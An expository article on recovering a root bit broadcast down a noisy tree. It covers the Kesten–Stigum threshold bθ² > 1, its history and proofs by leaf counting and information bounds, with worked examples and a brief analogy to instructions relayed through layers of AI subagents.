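# Recovering a bit broadcast down a noisy tree: the Kesten–Stigum threshold and what it says about hierarchies of AI agents

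## Setting up the problem: one bit, a noisy tree and an observer at the leaves

Broadcasting on a tree is a model in probability theory of how a message spreads through a branching network with unreliable links. The root, a single node at the top, holds one bit. It has several children, each child has several children of its own, and so on. Each child copies its parent's bit, but occasionally the copy is reversed. An observer sees only the bits in the bottom row, the leaves, and tries to work out the root's bit.

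If the links are reliable enough, the observer keeps some advantage over a coin toss however deep the tree grows; otherwise, the advantage shrinks toward zero with depth. The Kesten–Stigum threshold separates these cases and is named after two mathematicians whose 1966 work on branching populations contained it. Huang and Mossel (2025), in *Optimal Low degree hardness for Broadcasting on Trees*, trace the question to statistical physics and the study of evolutionary descent, where it arose independently. The same setup describes any message passed through layers of intermediaries, such as an instruction that an AI agent gives to subagents, which pass it to their own subagents.

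The threshold applies to all the leaves taken together, not to each leaf separately. A single leaf deep in the tree gives almost no evidence about the root, even at noise levels where an observer who sees the whole bottom row guesses the root correctly more than nine times in ten.

### The tree and its noise

Suppose every node has b children, so the tree has bⁿ nodes at depth n. The number b is called the branching factor. A fair coin toss sets the root's bit. Each child then receives its parent's bit, flipped with probability ε, the flip probability. Flips on different edges are independent. Because ε is the same whether the parent's bit is 0 or 1, communication engineers call each edge a binary symmetric channel.

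We need only consider values of ε below ½. An edge that reverses the bit 90% of the time is as informative as one that preserves it 90% of the time, because the observer can undo the expected reversals. Mézard and Montanari note in *Reconstruction on trees and spin glass transition* that swapping ε for 1 − ε turns one case into the other.

The mathematics is tidier with the values +1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0. Each edge then multiplies the bit by −1 with probability ε and by +1 with probability 1 − ε, so the average multiplier is

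θ = (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε.

This θ, the edge fidelity, is the correlation between a parent's bit and its child's. It equals 1 for perfect copying and 0 for pure noise. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000) point out in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* that, equivalently, the child copies its parent's bit with probability θ and otherwise gets its bit from a fresh coin toss. The toss gives the wrong bit half the time, so the total chance of a wrong bit is (1 − θ)/2, which equals ε. At ε = 0.1, for instance, 80% of edges copy and 20% redraw, and half of the redraws match the parent.

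The model makes favorable assumptions about both the observer and the errors. The observer knows ε and the whole shape of the tree, and reads every leaf correctly. The errors all have the same probability and are independent of each other. Of these assumptions, independence looks the least likely to hold in practice.

### A fading signal and a growing number of leaves

Follow one path from the root down to a leaf at depth n. The leaf's bit is the root's bit times n multipliers, one for each edge. The multipliers are independent, so the average of their product is θⁿ, and this is the correlation between the leaf and the root. It follows that the leaf agrees with the root with probability

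(1 + θⁿ)/2.

With ε = 0.1, this probability is 0.9 at depth 1, 0.82 at depth 2, 0.554 at depth 10 and 0.506 at depth 20. Along a single path, the signal decays exponentially with depth for any fixed amount of noise.

The number of leaves also grows exponentially. With three children per node, there are 59,049 leaves at depth 10 and about 3.5 billion at depth 20. Mossel explains in *Survey* that a single node becomes independent of the root as its depth goes to infinity, but the tree duplicates information, so the whole row of leaves may still hold a good deal of it.

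It is not obvious which effect is stronger. Averaging billions of leaves, each with a slight lean towards the truth, would give the right answer if their errors were independent, but leaves share ancestors and so inherit the same errors. When b = 3, a flip on an edge just below the root reverses the bit that a third of the tree inherits, and adding more descendants below that edge does not correct it.

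In the copy-or-redraw picture, a leaf is "connected" if every edge between it and the root made a faithful copy. There are (bθ)ⁿ connected leaves on average. When bθ ≤ 1, the connected lines die out and every deep leaf sits below at least one redraw, so the leaves carry no information about the root. *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (Lee, 2026) uses this argument to rule out recovery in that range. When bθ > 1, the lines can survive to any depth, so bθ = 1 is a natural guess for the dividing line.

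For a single bit this guess is wrong, because the observer cannot tell which leaves are connected. If b = 3 and ε = 0.25, then θ = 0.5 and bθ = 1.5, and at depth 10 about 58 of the 59,049 leaves are connected on average. Even if all the other leaves were independent coin tosses, which would make the observer's task easier than it really is, the difference between the numbers of +1s and −1s would typically vary by about √59,049 = 243 by chance, enough to hide a surplus of 58. At ε = 0.1, about 6,340 leaves are connected on average, and the surplus stands out from the chance variation.

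In general, this rough calculation compares a signal of size (bθ)ⁿ with a fluctuation of size √(bⁿ). The square of their ratio is (bθ²)ⁿ, which grows with depth if bθ² > 1 and shrinks if bθ² < 1. The calculation is only heuristic, because it treats the leaves as independent and considers only an observer who counts them. A cleverer observer might use the pattern in which the values appear. Nonetheless, bθ² = 1 is the exact threshold, even for the cleverest observer. Evans and colleagues found it surprising that a simple weighted count has the same threshold as the best possible method.

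### What counts as recovery

The best possible guess works out, from the full pattern of leaves, which root value is more probable, and names that one. Write its chance of being right at depth n as

½ + s_n.

A random guess is right half the time, so s_n, which lies between 0 and ½, is the observer's advantage over chance. *Accuracy-Memory Tradeoffs and Phase Transitions in Belief Propagation* (Jain, Koehler and colleagues, 2019) sets the problem up this way.

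The advantage can only fall, or at best stay level, as the tree deepens. To see why, imagine someone who holds the bits at depth n. That person could produce the bits at depth n + 1 without any help, by applying random flips at the right rate, and this would involve no further knowledge of the root. So anything one can infer from depth n + 1 one could also have inferred from depth n. A quantity that never rises and never goes below zero must settle at some limit. Recovery is possible if that limit is above zero, and impossible if it is zero. (The literature calls recovery "reconstruction", and calls the problem "solvable" where recovery is possible.)

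This requirement is weak in that a permanent advantage of one percentage point counts as recovery, though it would rarely be enough to act on. It also concerns only the limit. On any tree of finite depth, s_n is positive as long as ε is below ½. So on the side of the threshold where recovery fails, the guess gets worse with every added layer, but it may still be decent on a shallow tree.

Many papers define recovery through total variation distance instead, among them Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2008), in *The Kesten-Stigum Reconstruction Bound Is Tight for Roughly Symmetric Binary Channels*. Imagine running the broadcast many times with the root fixed at +1, and many times with it fixed at −1. Each set of runs gives a probability to every possible pattern of leaves. The total variation distance between these distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the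 same event. In symbols it is

½ Σ |P⁺(σ) − P⁻(σ)|,

where the sum runs over all leaf patterns σ. It is 0 if the patterns look the same whatever the root held, and 1 if no pattern can arise under both root values. The best guess is right with probability (1 + distance)/2, so the distance is simply 2s_n. Recovery therefore means that the two kinds of run never become indistinguishable. Mossel lists several further equivalents, including one in terms of mutual information (the number of bits that the leaves carry about the root), so results proved under one definition carry over to the others.

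### A worked example

In a tree of depth 1 with b = 3 and ε = 0.1, the observer sees three bits, each correct with probability 0.9. Only the number of +1s matters for guessing the root bit.

| Number of +1s | Probability if the root is +1 | Probability if the root is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.243 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.243 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.729 |

The best guess is +1 when two or three of the bits are +1, and −1 otherwise. It is right with probability 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, so s₁ = 0.472. The total variation distance is ½(0.728 + 0.216 + 0.216 + 0.728) = 0.944, which gives the same probability of being right, (1 + 0.944)/2 = 0.972.

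Since s_n never rises with depth, it cannot exceed 0.972 in any deeper tree with these settings. A deeper tree has more leaves, but an observer who sees only those leaves cannot guess the root's bit more reliably than one who sees the root's three children directly.

At depth 2 there are nine leaves in three groups. The majority of each group matches the group's parent with probability 0.972. The parent agrees with the root with probability 0.9, so the group's majority matches the root with probability 0.972 × 0.9 + 0.028 × 0.1 = 0.878. Taking the majority of three such estimates gives 0.959, and for a tree this small one can check that no other rule for using the nine leaves does better. If the same rule is applied level by level in deeper trees, its success rate falls towards 0.942 but never below it, so the best guess does at least that well at any depth.

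The same sums at ε = 0.25 come out quite differently:

| | ε = 0.1 (bθ² = 1.92) | ε = 0.25 (bθ² = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| One leaf, depth 1 | 0.900 | 0.750 |
| All leaves, depth 1 | 0.972 | 0.844 |
| One leaf, depth 2 | 0.820 | 0.625 |
| All leaves, depth 2 | 0.959 | 0.748 |
| One leaf, in the limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All leaves, in the limit | at least 0.942 | 0.5 |

At depth 2, an observer of the noisier tree can still guess the root bit correctly three times in four. Only the bottom row of the table shows the threshold's effect.

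### The threshold

For symmetric bit flips on a tree where every node has b children, recovery is possible if and only if

bθ² > 1.

Solving for the flip probability gives the critical value

ε_c = (1 − 1/√b)/2.

Recovery is possible when ε is below ε_c and impossible when it is above. Evans and colleagues report from earlier work on regular trees that recovery also fails exactly at ε_c. The proofs of possibility and impossibility are quite different, and impossibility is much harder to prove.

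| Branching factor b | Lowest edge fidelity, 1/√b | Critical flip probability ε_c | Agreement of one leaf at depth 4 when ε = ε_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.146 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.211 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.276 | 0.520 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0.50005 |

Adding children to each node lets the tree tolerate more noise, but each extra child helps less than the one before. Going from two children to three raises the critical flip probability by about 6.5 percentage points, while going from ten to a hundred raises it by less than 11. The branching factor has to exceed 1/θ², so halving the edge fidelity θ quadruples the number of children each node needs.

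Real trees are seldom so regular. Evans and colleagues extended the theorem to every infinite tree by replacing b with the tree's "branching number", which measures how fast the tree spreads, allowing for lopsided growth. If all the nodes on a level have the same number of children, the long-run growth rate of the levels determines the critical value. For example, a tree whose nodes have two children and eight children on alternate levels grows by a factor of 16 every two levels, or 4 per level on average, so its critical flip probability is 0.25. If each node has a random number of children, drawn independently from the same distribution, then according to Lee the mean number replaces b, provided the tree does not die out. At the critical value itself, the bit can be recovered on some irregular trees but not on others.

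The formula is also specific to two values and symmetric errors. With five or more possible messages, for example, recovery can still be possible where the formula predicts it is not.

The last column of the table concerns single leaves. When each node has ten children and the noise is at the recovery threshold ε_c, a leaf only four levels down agrees with the root 50.5% of the time. The probability of agreement at depth n, (1 + θⁿ)/2, does not depend on b, so extra siblings help an observer who reads all the leaves but don't make any one leaf more accurate. The same formula gives the average share of leaves that hold the right bit. With b = 3 and ε = 0.1, about 45% of the leaves at depth 10 are wrong on average, even though an observer who combines them is right at least 94% of the time.

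So the threshold is the right test when someone draws one conclusion from all the leaves together. The requirement is much stricter when each leaf acts on its own copy of the bit. For a leaf at depth 5 to agree with the root 95% of the time, θ⁵ must be at least 0.9, which means a flip probability of at most about 1% per edge, whereas the threshold for b = 3 allows up to 21%.

### Where the result came from

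Kesten and Stigum (1966), in *Additional limit theorems for indecomposable multidimensional Galton-Watson processes*, studied populations in which individuals of several types reproduce at random, and asked how the numbers of each type behave after many generations. If each individual's type is a bit, the last generation corresponds to the leaves of the tree. Huang and Mossel credit them with finding the threshold above which a simple count of the types retains some information about the ancestor and below which such counts fail.

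Physicists reached the question through the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet. Each site has a spin, up or down, and neighbouring spins tend to agree, more strongly at low temperatures. On a tree this is the same model as the noisy broadcast, with ε/(1 − ε) = exp(−2J/t), where J is the strength of the interaction and t is the temperature, so a higher temperature means more noise. Physicists asked whether the magnet's disordered state is "pure", which on a tree means that very distant spins carry no information about the centre and recovery is therefore impossible.

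In Evans and colleagues' account, Spitzer claimed in 1975 that the state is pure at every temperature, which would mean that recovery never happens. Kamae published a counterexample in 1977 that covered every θ above 1/√b. A year later Moore and Snell showed that the counterexample followed from Kesten and Stigum's results, which had been in print for over a decade. They also noted that the problem remained open for θ between 1/b and 1/√b, where connected lines survive but nobody knew whether an observer could use them.

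That gap took until 1995 to close. Bleher published a proof in 1990, but correspondence with Hans-Otto Georgii revealed a missing factor in its main recursion, and the first repair worked only for branching factors up to six. In *On the Purity of the Limiting Gibbs State for the Ising Model*, Bleher, Ruiz and Zagrebnov then gave a proof for every b, adapting methods that other physicists had developed for a related model with random interactions. Ioffe found a more streamlined argument soon afterwards, and Evans and colleagues settled the question for general trees in 2000.

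The threshold has since appeared in problems that don't involve sending a message. In evolutionary biology, where a flip is a mutation, *Evolutionary Trees and the Ising Model on the Bethe Lattice* gives a method for reconstructing a family tree of n species from genetic sequences of length proportional to log n, provided that mutation probabilities (restricted to discrete values) stay below 0.146, the critical value for b = 2. In community detection, where the aim is to find two hidden groups in a network from its links alone, Mossel, Sly and Sohn (2022) describe in *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* how the same condition, with the average number of links per member in place of b, determines whether any method can beat random guessing.

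## Showing that the root can be recovered: counting the leaves

To prove that recovery is possible, we only need to find one decoder that works. The simplest candidate is the leaf count, which adds up the leaf values, guesses +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative, and tosses a coin for a tie. This majority vote does not use the leaves' positions in the tree, so it is not the most accurate decoder, but for symmetric bit flips it works at every noise level where any decoder does.

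The rough calculation that pointed to bθ² = 1 treated the leaves as independent. A proof has to account for their shared ancestors.

### The average total and its spread

Let S_n be the sum of the ±1 values of the leaves at depth n. If the root is +1, each leaf has average value θⁿ, so the average of S_n is (bθ)ⁿ. If the root is −1, the average is −(bθ)ⁿ. The vote is useful if the random variation in S_n is not much larger than the gap between these averages. We can measure that variation by the second moment, E[S_n²], the average of S_n², which is the same for both root values.

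Squaring the sum produces one term for every ordered pair of leaves, including each leaf paired with itself. If two leaves have their last common ancestor at depth j, each leaf's value is the ancestor's value times the n − j multipliers on the path down to that leaf. The product of the two leaf values is therefore the ancestor's value squared, which is (±1)² = 1, times 2(n − j) independent multipliers, so its average is θ^{2(n−j)}.

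It remains to count the pairs. A given leaf's ancestor at depth j has b^{n−j} leaves below it. Of these, b^{n−j−1} also lie below the leaf's ancestor at depth j + 1, so the other (1 − 1/b)b^{n−j} leaves split off exactly at depth j. There are bⁿ choices for the first leaf, which gives

E[S_n²] = bⁿ + bⁿ(1 − 1/b) Σ_{j=0}^{n−1} b^{n−j} θ^{2(n−j)}.

Dividing by the square of the average total, (bθ)^{2n}, leaves

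E[S_n²]/(bθ)^{2n} = (bθ²)^{−n} + (1 − 1/b) Σ_{j=0}^{n−1} (bθ²)^{−j}.

A tree with b = 3, ε = 0.1 and depth 2 has nine leaves and 81 ordered pairs of leaves. Nine pair a leaf with itself and contribute 1 each, 18 pair siblings and contribute 0.64 each, and 54 pair cousins and contribute 0.4096 each, for a total of 42.64. The average of S₂ is 5.76, whose square is 33.18. The ratio of the total to this square is 1.285, which matches the formula.

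The ratio stays bounded exactly when bθ² > 1. If bθ² exceeds 1, the terms of the sum shrink geometrically and the ratio converges to (b − 1)θ²/(bθ² − 1). If it equals 1, every term is 1 and the ratio is 1 + (1 − 1/b)n, which grows without limit. If it is below 1, the ratio grows exponentially.

This confirms the rough comparison of a signal of (bθ)ⁿ with a fluctuation of b^{n/2}, with one correction. Even above the threshold, the ratio stays greater than 1 (about 1.39 for b = 3 and ε = 0.1), because leaves inherit errors from common ancestors. If the leaves erred independently, the ratio would fall to 1 and the vote would become perfect as the tree deepened.

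### From a correlation to a success rate

The reciprocal of the ratio is the squared correlation between S_n and the root's bit. Call it ρ_n². It lies between 0 and 1, and above the threshold it tends to

ρ² = (bθ² − 1)/((b − 1)θ²).

Gu, Roozbehani and Polyanskiy (2020), in *Broadcasting on trees near criticality*, obtain an equivalent expression by simplifying an earlier bound from Evans and colleagues.

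We still have to turn the correlation into a probability of guessing the root correctly. To do this, Mossel and Evans et al. both use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the square of the average of a product is at most the product of the average squares. One version of the argument follows.

Let m be the probability that the root is +1 given the leaves, minus the probability that it is −1. This number lies between −1 and 1, and the best guess is right with probability (1 + |m|)/2. The average of the root's bit times S_n is (bθ)ⁿ. Replacing the root's bit by m leaves that average unchanged, since S_n depends only on the leaves. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

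(bθ)^{2n} ≤ E[m²] · E[S_n²], so E[m²] ≥ ρ_n².

Because |m| is at most 1, it is at least as large as m². The average of |m| is therefore at least ρ_n² too, and the best guess is right with probability at least

(1 + ρ_n²)/2.

Above the threshold ρ_n² never drops below its positive limit ρ², which proves that recovery is possible.

For b = 3 and ε = 0.1, θ² is 0.64 and bθ² is 1.92, so ρ² = 0.92/1.28, or about 0.72. The best guess is therefore right at least 86% of the time at any depth. Applying majority level by level gave a better figure for the same tree, 94%, but the formula behind the 86% bound gives a positive advantage all the way up to the threshold.

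The same lower bound applies to the majority vote, because the argument also works for an observer who knows only the total S_n, and such an observer can do no better than follow its sign. Evans and colleagues proved this by induction on depth for trees in which all nodes on a level have the same number of children and the same flip probability. Without the proof, some positive total might have been more likely under a root of −1. A majority vote also requires no knowledge of ε.

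Close to the threshold, the guaranteed advantage is probably far below the true one. If ε lies a small distance τ below its critical value, the guaranteed advantage shrinks in proportion to τ. Gu and colleagues conjecture from numerical bounds that the true advantage on binary trees shrinks only like √τ, which is much larger when τ is small. They also found that the earlier paper's lower bound on mutual information was too large by a factor of two, but its bound on the success rate still holds.

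Treating S_n as a bell curve with the right mean and variance gives a sharper figure, which is tolerably accurate near the threshold but badly wrong at low noise, as *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* (Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello, 2026) shows for binary trees. If exactly one of the two edges below the root flips, the two halves of the tree favour opposite values and the vote is equally likely to be right or wrong. The vote's error rate therefore cannot be less than ε. At ε = 0.01, the bell curve would put the error rate of a deep tree below one in a million, but the true rate is at least one in a hundred. The Cauchy–Schwarz floor holds whatever the shape of the distribution, and at this noise level it guarantees an error rate of no more than about 2%.

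Below the threshold, ρ_n² tends to zero, so the proof no longer shows that the root can be recovered. *Information flow on trees* (Mossel and Peres, 2003) proves that when bθ² < 1, the numbers of leaves showing each value become independent of the root as the tree deepens. This doesn't follow from ρ_n² tending to zero, because a quantity can be uncorrelated with the root's bit and still depend on it. For example, the total might be a multiple of four more often under one root value.

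### What the threshold says about a shallow tree

The formula for ρ_n² is exact at every depth, so it also applies to trees with only a few levels. Take b = 3 and ε = 0.3, which is well past the critical value of 0.211. Here θ = 0.4 and bθ² = 0.48. At depth 3 the ratio is

0.48⁻³ + ⅔(1 + 0.48⁻¹ + 0.48⁻²) = 9.04 + 4.95 = 13.99,

so the squared correlation is 1/13.99, or about 0.07. The guarantee is then a success rate of 53.6%. Working out the full distribution of the total for the 27 leaves shows that a majority vote is actually right 61% of the time, while a single leaf is right 53% of the time.

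The table gives the squared correlation for b = 3 at four noise levels, two on each side of the threshold.

| Depth | ε = 0.1 (bθ² = 1.92) | ε = 0.2 (bθ² = 1.08) | ε = 0.22 (bθ² = 0.94) | ε = 0.3 (bθ² = 0.48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.842 | 0.628 | 0.578 | 0.364 |
| 3 | 0.748 | 0.377 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.719 | 0.189 | 0.093 | 0.0004 |
| 30 | 0.719 | 0.122 | 0.016 | below 10⁻⁹ |
| Limit | 0.719 | 0.111 | 0 | 0 |

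The middle columns lie on opposite sides of the threshold, but they differ little at depth 3. In a finite tree, the squared correlation does not jump at the critical value. A three-level tree that fails the test (ε = 0.22) has a higher squared correlation than a ten-level tree that passes it (ε = 0.2).

The threshold does describe how much is lost by adding depth. Well past the threshold, on the unfavorable side, each extra level multiplies the squared correlation by roughly bθ², so at ε = 0.3 every level removes about half of what was left. *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (2026) reports the same geometric decay for trees in which each node has a random, Poisson-distributed number of children. On the favorable side, the loss eventually stops, but the remaining correlation may be too small to be useful in practice. At ε = 0.2, the majority vote's eventual success rate is about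 64%, according to a bell-curve estimate.

The threshold is a better guide for deeper trees. Garnier-Brun and colleagues find that in binary trees, where the critical value of ε is 0.146, the limiting behavior only appears when ε differs from that value by more than about 1/(4√2 · n), where n is the depth. This margin is about 0.018 for a tree ten levels deep and about 0.06 for one three levels deep, so the threshold is a poor guide for a three-level binary tree when ε is between roughly 0.09 and 0.2. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to guess the root of simulated trees with 6 to 14 levels. Past the threshold, the error rose only slowly towards one half as depth increased.

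For a tree of known, modest depth, it therefore makes more sense to calculate ρ_n² directly than to ask which side of the threshold the tree is on.

### Uneven trees

On an irregular tree, the branching number takes the place of b. *Some Highlights*, the opening chapter of a textbook on probability, defines it by treating the tree as a network of pipes. Water enters at the root and divides at each node among the pipes leading to the children. A pipe that ends at distance n from the root can carry at most λ⁻ⁿ units of water. The branching number is the value of λ below which some water can flow forever and above which none can. If every node has b children, the branching number is b, because splitting one unit of water evenly sends b⁻ⁿ units through each pipe that ends at distance n.

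The branching number can differ sharply from the rate at which the levels grow. Peres (1999), in *Probability on Trees*, describes a tree with 2ⁿ nodes at level n, as in a binary tree. On every level after the first, however, the nodes in the left half have one child each and those in the right half have three. The descendants of any node off the extreme right-hand path eventually all lie in the left half, where they stop branching. The tree's branching number is therefore 1, and recovery fails for every flip probability above zero, even though level 30 has more than a billion nodes.

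A plain count is also a poor choice on an uneven tree, because large families get too many votes. Evans and colleagues instead weight the leaves by treating the tree as an electrical circuit. With equal noise on all edges, an edge that ends k steps from the root gets resistance (1 − θ²)/θ^{2k}. Current runs from the root to the leaves, and each leaf's value counts in proportion to the current that reaches it, divided by the leaf's own correlation with the root. No other weighting of this kind has a smaller variance, and its squared correlation with the root is

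1/(1 + total resistance).

For example, suppose the root has two children, one with nine leaves below it and the other with a single leaf, and ε = 0.1 on every edge. A plain count gives the single leaf 10% of the weight. Weighting by the current gives it 31%, because the other nine leaves share a parent and so much of their evidence is the same. The squared correlation rises from 0.65 to 0.69. On a regular tree the current divides evenly, and the method reduces to the plain leaf count.

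### One bad level

An intermediate case is a tree in which all nodes on a level are alike but the levels differ. Suppose the nodes just above level k have b_k children each, and the edges down to level k have fidelity θ_k. Define the running product

P_k = (b₁θ₁²)(b₂θ₂²)…(b_kθ_k²).

The circuit calculation, which also covers edges with different amounts of noise, then gives

1/ρ_n² = 1 + Σ_{k=1}^{n} (1 − θ_k²)/P_k.

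Recovery is possible if the running product grows geometrically, because the sum then converges, and impossible if the product shrinks towards zero. So recovery can still be possible when a level has bθ² below 1, provided other levels offset it. A level at 0.48, for example, needs another above 2.08. Borgs and colleagues similarly build the noise into the branching number, which moves the critical value to 1.

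The order of the levels doesn't change the final product, but it does change the sum. A bad level lowers P_k at its own position and at every later one, so it inflates almost every term of the sum if it is near the root, but only the last few if it is near the leaves.

A five-level tree with b = 3 and ε = 0.1 has ρ₅² = 0.73. We can weaken one level by raising its flip probability to 0.3 or by giving each node above it only one child.

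| Position of the bad level | ρ₅² with ε = 0.3 on that level | ρ₅² with one child per node on that level |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, just below the root | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Level 3 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Level 5, just above the leaves | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Within each column, the trees have the same number of leaves, and each leaf is equally reliable on its own. In the noisy column, for example, every tree has 243 leaves, and each leaf agrees with the root 58% of the time. The trees differ in how many leaves share each error. A flip on the bottom level affects only one leaf, and the leaves around it outweigh it, but a flip on the top level reverses the bit that 81 leaves inherit.

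No decoder can recover information lost between the root and its children, since the leaves never hold more information about the root than those children do. If the root has three children, each right 70% of the time, the best guess from the leaves is right at most 78.4% of the time. If the root has a single child, reached with ε = 0.1, the limit is 90%. These limits apply however wide and reliable the rest of the tree is. Anyone who can add only a limited number of extra branches or cleaner links should probably start near the root.

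### Majority on randomly growing trees

Researchers have also studied majority voting in a related problem that is easy to confuse with this one. In a random recursive tree, nodes arrive one at a time. Each new node attaches to an existing node chosen at random and copies that node's bit, flipping it with probability ε. The observer sees the whole tree and the bit at every node, but does not know which node is the root.

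*Broadcasting on random recursive trees* (Addario-Berry, Devroye and colleagues, 2020) introduced this version and found that, for ε up to ½, a majority vote over all the nodes beats chance in the limit only when ε is below ¼. We can again explain the cutoff by comparing signal with fluctuation. Let D be the number of nodes that agree with the root minus the number that disagree, after n arrivals. The next node copies a random existing node with fidelity θ, so D changes by θD/n on average. The signal in D therefore grows like n^θ, while random fluctuations grow like √n. The signal outgrows the fluctuations when θ > ½, which means ε < ¼.

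Kardas, Shneer and Wachtel (2026), in *Broadcasting on Random Trees*, turned this into an explicit error bound. They rescale the imbalance to remove its average growth, which makes it a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. When θ > ½, the martingale's variance stays bounded, so Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity is far from its average, gives an upper bound on the probability that the majority is wrong. The method also covers trees in which new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many children. An earlier approach of the same type showed only that the error is at most of order √ε, whereas the new bound is proportional to ε.

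For uniform attachment, the limiting error is at most 8ε, and a more precise version of the bound is close to 4ε when ε is small. The more precise bound is about 4% at ε = 0.01 and 24% at ε = 0.05. By ε = 0.1 it exceeds one half, so it no longer shows that the vote beats chance, although the vote still does.

The value ¼ marks where one decoder fails, not where recovery becomes impossible, so it is not a Kesten–Stigum threshold for these trees. Addario-Berry and colleagues also studied a rule that reads the bit at the tree's centroid, the node whose removal leaves the largest remaining piece as small as possible. In the limit, this rule is wrong with probability at most ε, and never more than about 35% of the time for ε up to ½. It works because the bits at the root and its early descendants are visible, and the tree's shape shows roughly where those nodes are. In the classical problem, the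 observer knows exactly where the root is but sees only the bits in the bottom row, and so cannot read any node near the root.

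## Showing that the root cannot be recovered: limits on information flow

When bθ² is below 1, the leaf count fails, but this doesn't show that recovery is impossible. For example, a decoder that reads only one leaf fails at every noise level above zero, but only because it ignores useful evidence in the other leaves.

A proof of impossibility has to cover every possible rule for reading the leaves. Adding up the evidence from individual leaves is not enough, because several leaves together can reveal something about the root that none of them reveals alone. In a standard example that Evans and colleagues mention, two fair coins are tossed and a third bit records whether they match. Each coin alone is independent of the third bit, but the two together determine it. The proof must rule out this kind of joint evidence across all the leaves.

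### Unbroken lines of copying

The simplest such proof follows unbroken lines of copies from the root in the copy-or-redraw picture. If no line reaches the leaves, no decoder can beat a coin toss. Let q_n be the probability that at least one line reaches depth n. The best guess from the leaves at that depth is right with probability at most (1 + q_n)/2.

An unbroken line runs through a given child if the first edge copies and a line continues from that child for another n − 1 levels. The b children are independent, so

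q_n = 1 − (1 − θq_{n−1})^b, with q₀ = 1.

As noted earlier, the lines die out when bθ ≤ 1, so q_n tends to zero. At bθ = 1 the average number of lines stays at one, but only because a few trees have many lines while most have none.

Mossel gives a version of the argument that also works for messages with more than two values. It compares two broadcasts that have different root values but whose random draws match as closely as possible. If the broadcasts disagree at a node, they disagree at each of its children with probability θ. When bθ ≤ 1, the disagreements die out and both broadcasts end with the same leaves, so the root value can't be recovered from the leaves.

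This argument rules out recovery only at noise levels well above the true critical value. With three children per node, it requires ε to be at least 0.333, but the critical value is 0.211. With ten children, the values are 0.45 and 0.342. At b = 3 and ε = 0.25, unbroken lines survive forever with probability 0.76, so the argument does not rule out a success rate of 88% at any depth, although the true rate approaches 50% as depth grows.

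The value bθ = 1 is nonetheless the exact threshold for whether a row of leaves all set to +1 still favours a +1 root as the tree grows arbitrarily deep. Evans and colleagues report from earlier work that the influence of such a row survives at any depth exactly when bθ > 1. With b = 3 and ε = 0.25, the probability of a +1 root given all +1 leaves is at least 94%, however deep the tree. Between the two thresholds, some leaf patterns strongly favour one root value, but real broadcasts produce them too rarely to help recover the root.

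### Replacing the tree with separate chains

Evans and colleagues closed most of the gap with a bound on the mutual information between the root and the leaves, in bits. For a tree of depth n,

information ≤ Σ θ^{2n} = (bθ²)ⁿ,

where the sum runs over the bⁿ leaves. If bθ² < 1, the bound shrinks to zero, and every decoder fails.

The square arises because a bit whose correlation with the root is c carries at most c² bits of information about the root. For example, a leaf that agrees with the root 75% of the time has a correlation of 0.5 and carries 0.19 bits. A leaf with half that correlation carries 0.046 bits, about a quarter as much. A leaf at depth n has correlation θⁿ, so it carries at most θ^{2n} bits.

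The remaining step is to show that the leaves together carry no more information about the root than the sum of what each carries alone. Leaves in the tree share edges, so their readings are not generally independent given the root. Evans and colleagues proved that giving each leaf a separate chain from the root, with the same length and noise as its original path, never reduces the observer's information. Readings from separate chains are independent given the root, so together they reveal at most the sum of what each reveals alone, and the same bound therefore holds for the tree.

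In the smallest case, a fork, the root has one child, which has two children. If ε = 0.1, then θ = 0.8, and each of the two leaves has correlation 0.64 with the root. Because the leaves share a parent, they also have correlation 0.64 with each other. If two separate two-step chains replace the fork, each end still has correlation 0.64 with the root, but the correlation between the ends falls to 0.41.

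An observer of the chains can imitate the fork without knowing the root's bit:

1. Keep the first reading as it is.
2. Keep the second reading with probability 1/(1 + θ²), here 0.61.
3. Otherwise, overwrite the second reading with a copy of the first.

The correlation between the two readings rises to 0.61 × 0.41 + 0.39 = 0.64, as in the fork. Each reading's correlation with the root stays at 0.64, since both original readings had that value. Because the model is symmetric between +1 and −1, these three correlations determine the joint distribution of the root and the two leaves, so the imitation is exact. The observer produced it by discarding some of the information from the chains, so the fork can't be more informative than the chains.

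The same step can be applied to a larger tree at each branching node in turn, although each prong of the fork now ends in a whole subtree of leaves. A leaf pattern and the same pattern with every bit flipped are equally likely overall, so the only evidence about the root is which of the two appeared. Each prong therefore still gives a single bit, as in the small fork. If one prong is less reliable than the other, the observer overwrites its reading with a suitably noisy copy of the more reliable one. Repeating the step until no two leaves share an edge turns the tree into separate chains and proves the bound.

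The same bound holds for any set of nodes that cuts the root off from the leaves, with each node at depth k contributing θ^{2k}. The cut with the smallest total gives the tightest bound. If the root has only one child, the leaves carry at most θ² bits of information about the root.

Jain and colleagues found a shorter proof for regular trees. They compare the distributions of leaf patterns under the two root values using a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easy the distributions are to tell apart. The b subtrees below the root are independent given the root's bit, so their divergences add. Each noisy edge multiplies the divergence by at most θ², so each extra level multiplies it by at most bθ².

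Two of the four authors, Evans and Schulman, had already proved a similar inequality while studying circuits with unreliable components, where several paths can connect the same two points. It sums θ^{2 × length} over all the paths. Evans and colleagues later remarked that this inequality already ruled out recovery on regular trees with bθ² < 1, but nobody made the connection at the time, and physicists still regarded the question as open.

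### Exactly at the threshold

When bθ² = 1, the information bound equals one bit at every depth. The root holds only one bit, so the bound does not rule out even perfect recovery. Settling this case requires accounting for the overlap between the evidence from different leaves, which the sum over leaves ignores.

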